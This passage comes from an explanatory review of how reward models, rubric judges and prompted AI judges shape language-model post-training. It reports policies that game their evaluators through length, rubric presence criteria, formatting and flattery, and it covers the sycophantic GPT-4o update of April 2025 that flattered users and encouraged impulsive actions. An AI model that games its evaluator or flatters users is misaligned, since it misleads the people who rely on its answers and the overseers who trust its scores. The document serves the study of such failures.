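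In the rubrics analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. Answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

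Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the medical answers had improved by asking GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the trained policy's answers with the original policy's. These judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, ratings without the rubric rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

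The rubric must explain the reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. The evidence that the presence criteria caused the extra length is only correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric.

Those results came from a policy trained with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. The problem was worse with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. In the medical runs with the weaker judge, the share of this new credit that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was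 still improving when training ended.

### Policies trained on different evaluators

*RightDiff* comes close to comparing evaluators directly. It trains separate policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, using labels from different sources. The RightDiff judge is fine-tuned to list the differences between two answers, decide which ones matter, and then give a verdict. RubricRM is a fine-tuned judge that writes a rubric. The table shows win rates on two sets of open-ended requests, with a length-adjusted version of the AlpacaEval score.

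| Source of labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.8% | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| UltraFeedback, scored by GPT-4 | 52.8% | 33.7% | 38.7% |
| AI judge | 51.0% | 28.8% | 33.4% |
| Checklists | 54.6% | 36.2% | 37.1% |
| RubricRM | 52.9% | 47.0% | 41.3% |
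| RightDiff, 8 billion parameters | 56.4% | 47.1% | 42.5% |

The three policies with the highest AlpacaEval scores all learned from evaluators fine-tuned on preferences. But the policy trained against ArmoRM, which is also a fine-tuned reward model, gained little. Only the general AI judge lowered both AlpacaEval scores. The differences between the best policies are too small to rank them reliably.

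A language model picks the winners on both benchmarks, so a policy can score higher by learning a bias that this model shares with the evaluator. Response length seems to explain part of the gain on AlpacaEval. Training on RightDiff's labels raised the score by 13.6 points before the length adjustment and 6.3 after it. With Skywork's labels, the gains were 11.3 and 5.3. The adjustment removed just over half of the gain in both cases, although RightDiff's developers describe it as resistant to length shortcuts.

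*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for collecting preference data, reports the opposite result with one of Skywork's newer reward models. The model beat a prompted Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters on RewardBench 2. But in early experiments, policies trained on the reward model's scores got significantly worse, so the developers used the prompted judge.

An evaluator's benchmark accuracy is generally an imperfect guide to how well it will train a policy. Lamparth cites an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 with best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with reinforcement learning.

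Training against a fine-tuned judge can also make a policy worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained against small fine-tuned Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict. All the policies eventually earned very high scores from their own judges. When a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored them, the policies trained against non-reasoning judges fell to a very low score. Those trained against reasoning judges reached a higher peak, and their scores then fell less as training continued. Because gpt-oss-120b is also a model, its scores might not reveal faults it shares with the small judges.

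Tasks with known answers avoid this uncertainty. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on maths problems, changing only the reward. Two of the rewards came from evaluators built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was a prompted judge, which gave the probability that an answer was correct. The other was a typed decision model that their company, FuturixAI, had trained without reward-model data. The researchers adjusted both evaluators' probabilities using the same 1,024 labelled answers. The table shows accuracy on new problems, checked against reference answers.

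| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Prompted judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Reference answers | 76.9% |

Training against either evaluator improved the policy, and training against the decision model worked as well as training against the reference answers. The decision model's 1.3-point lead over the prompted judge could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). The decision model had been much better calibrated on the policy's own answers (expected calibration error of 7 points, compared with 14). Better calibration may have helped little because training compared eight answers to each problem, and in 57% of cases all eight were correct or all eight were wrong.

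Training on the decision model's rewards raised the average answer length from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training on reference answers raised it almost as much, to 1,049, although that reward did not favor longer answers. A policy can therefore write longer answers because the extra reasoning helps, so growth in length alone does not show that it has learned a bias.

The decision model did less well on training problems that the starting policy usually failed. It gave the policy's answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy trained against it reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on reference answers, though this difference could also be due to chance.

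People rarely score the results of such experiments. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human annotators and four language models each compared a trained policy with its starting point. The human majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, while the models' majority preferred the trained policy in 63.3% and the original in 13.3%. Both groups favored the trained policy, but people called more ties. The annotators were not experts, and the test was small. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained policies on labels read from a judge's activations and also used human labels to test them.

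### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed model involves feedback from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, and that a GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much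 focus on short-term feedback.

The formula shows how a moderate change in weights could have such an effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correcting answer 0.3 points above an agreeing one, user feedback scores the agreeing answer 0.2 points above the correcting one, and the starting policy agrees half the time. With β = 0.1, training lowers the rate of agreement to 27%. If the developer halves the weight of the primary signal, the agreeing answer leads by 0.05 points and training raises the rate to 62%, although each signal still ranks the two answers the same way.

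OpenAI's account is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its conclusions as an early assessment. The company published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, no figures for the weights and no description of the primary signal. The case therefore can't show how much the ratings contributed, or whether a reward model trained on preference pairs would have had the same effect.

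The account is clearer about why tests missed the problem. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and its automated tests looked good. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because users had responded well. A trial that measures whether users are pleased is a poor check on a model that may have learned to please them, because the trial shares the bias of the training signal.

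### When two evaluators are better than one

A second evaluator helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two evaluators are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on 4% of pairs and disagree on 32%, which the developer can discard or send to people. Of the verdicts they agree on, 6% are wrong. If they are both wrong on 12% of pairs, they disagree on 16%, and 14% of their shared verdicts are wrong.

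Averaging two evaluators' scores removes a bias only if the evaluators have equal and opposite biases. If one gives lists a bonus of 0.64 and the other is neutral, the average bonus is 0.32. With β = 0.1, a policy that started with lists in half its answers would still end up using them in 96%. Taking the lower score would remove the bonus if the second evaluator were neutral and both used the same scale, but if the second evaluator penalised lists, the policy would learn to avoid them.

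Whether a prompted judge and a fine-tuned evaluator complement each other depends on the feature. They could on flattery, because the prompted judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured it and the reward models did not. On length, Skywork's newer reward models sometimes mark down long correct answers, while Llama and Gemini judges reward padding. The two are much less likely to complement each other on formatting, because both tend to favour it.

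A prompted judge can also catch some of a reward model's stranger preferences. Lamparth describes an audit of the Skywork model used in the length experiment. Other researchers rewrote answers to add features without changing their length. Of 17 features, the reward model favoured 10 that a frontier judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. This shows that the two evaluators have some different faults, but it doesn't show how many they share.

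Pairing two prompted judges may add less, even if they differ greatly in ability, because they can make similar kinds of mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as gpt-oss-120b, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Fine-tuned and prompted evaluators are also more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a base model or learn from labels that the same model wrote.

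Combining an evaluator with an exact check is safer, because the check doesn't respond to style. For problems that the policy usually failed, Agnihotri and Kapoor also tried a reward that gave full marks when the final answer matched the reference answer. Wrong attempts got partial credit based on the decision model's estimate of how far they got before the first mistake. This gave the policy something to learn from when all eight attempts failed, which happened in 42% to 51% of cases. The policy reached 75.7% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with reference answers alone, a difference too small to show a benefit.

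A second evaluator can also monitor training without contributing to the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. The gap will not reveal a preference that both judges share equally, such as one for markdown, because both sets of scores rise together as the policy uses more markdown.

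Evaluators can also become less independent of each other during training. Two evaluators may make different mistakes on an ordinary test set, but a policy trained on their combined score will move towards answers that both overrate. The second evaluator is no longer an independent check once a developer adds it to the reward. The developer then needs to check the policy against human votes or reference answers not used in training.
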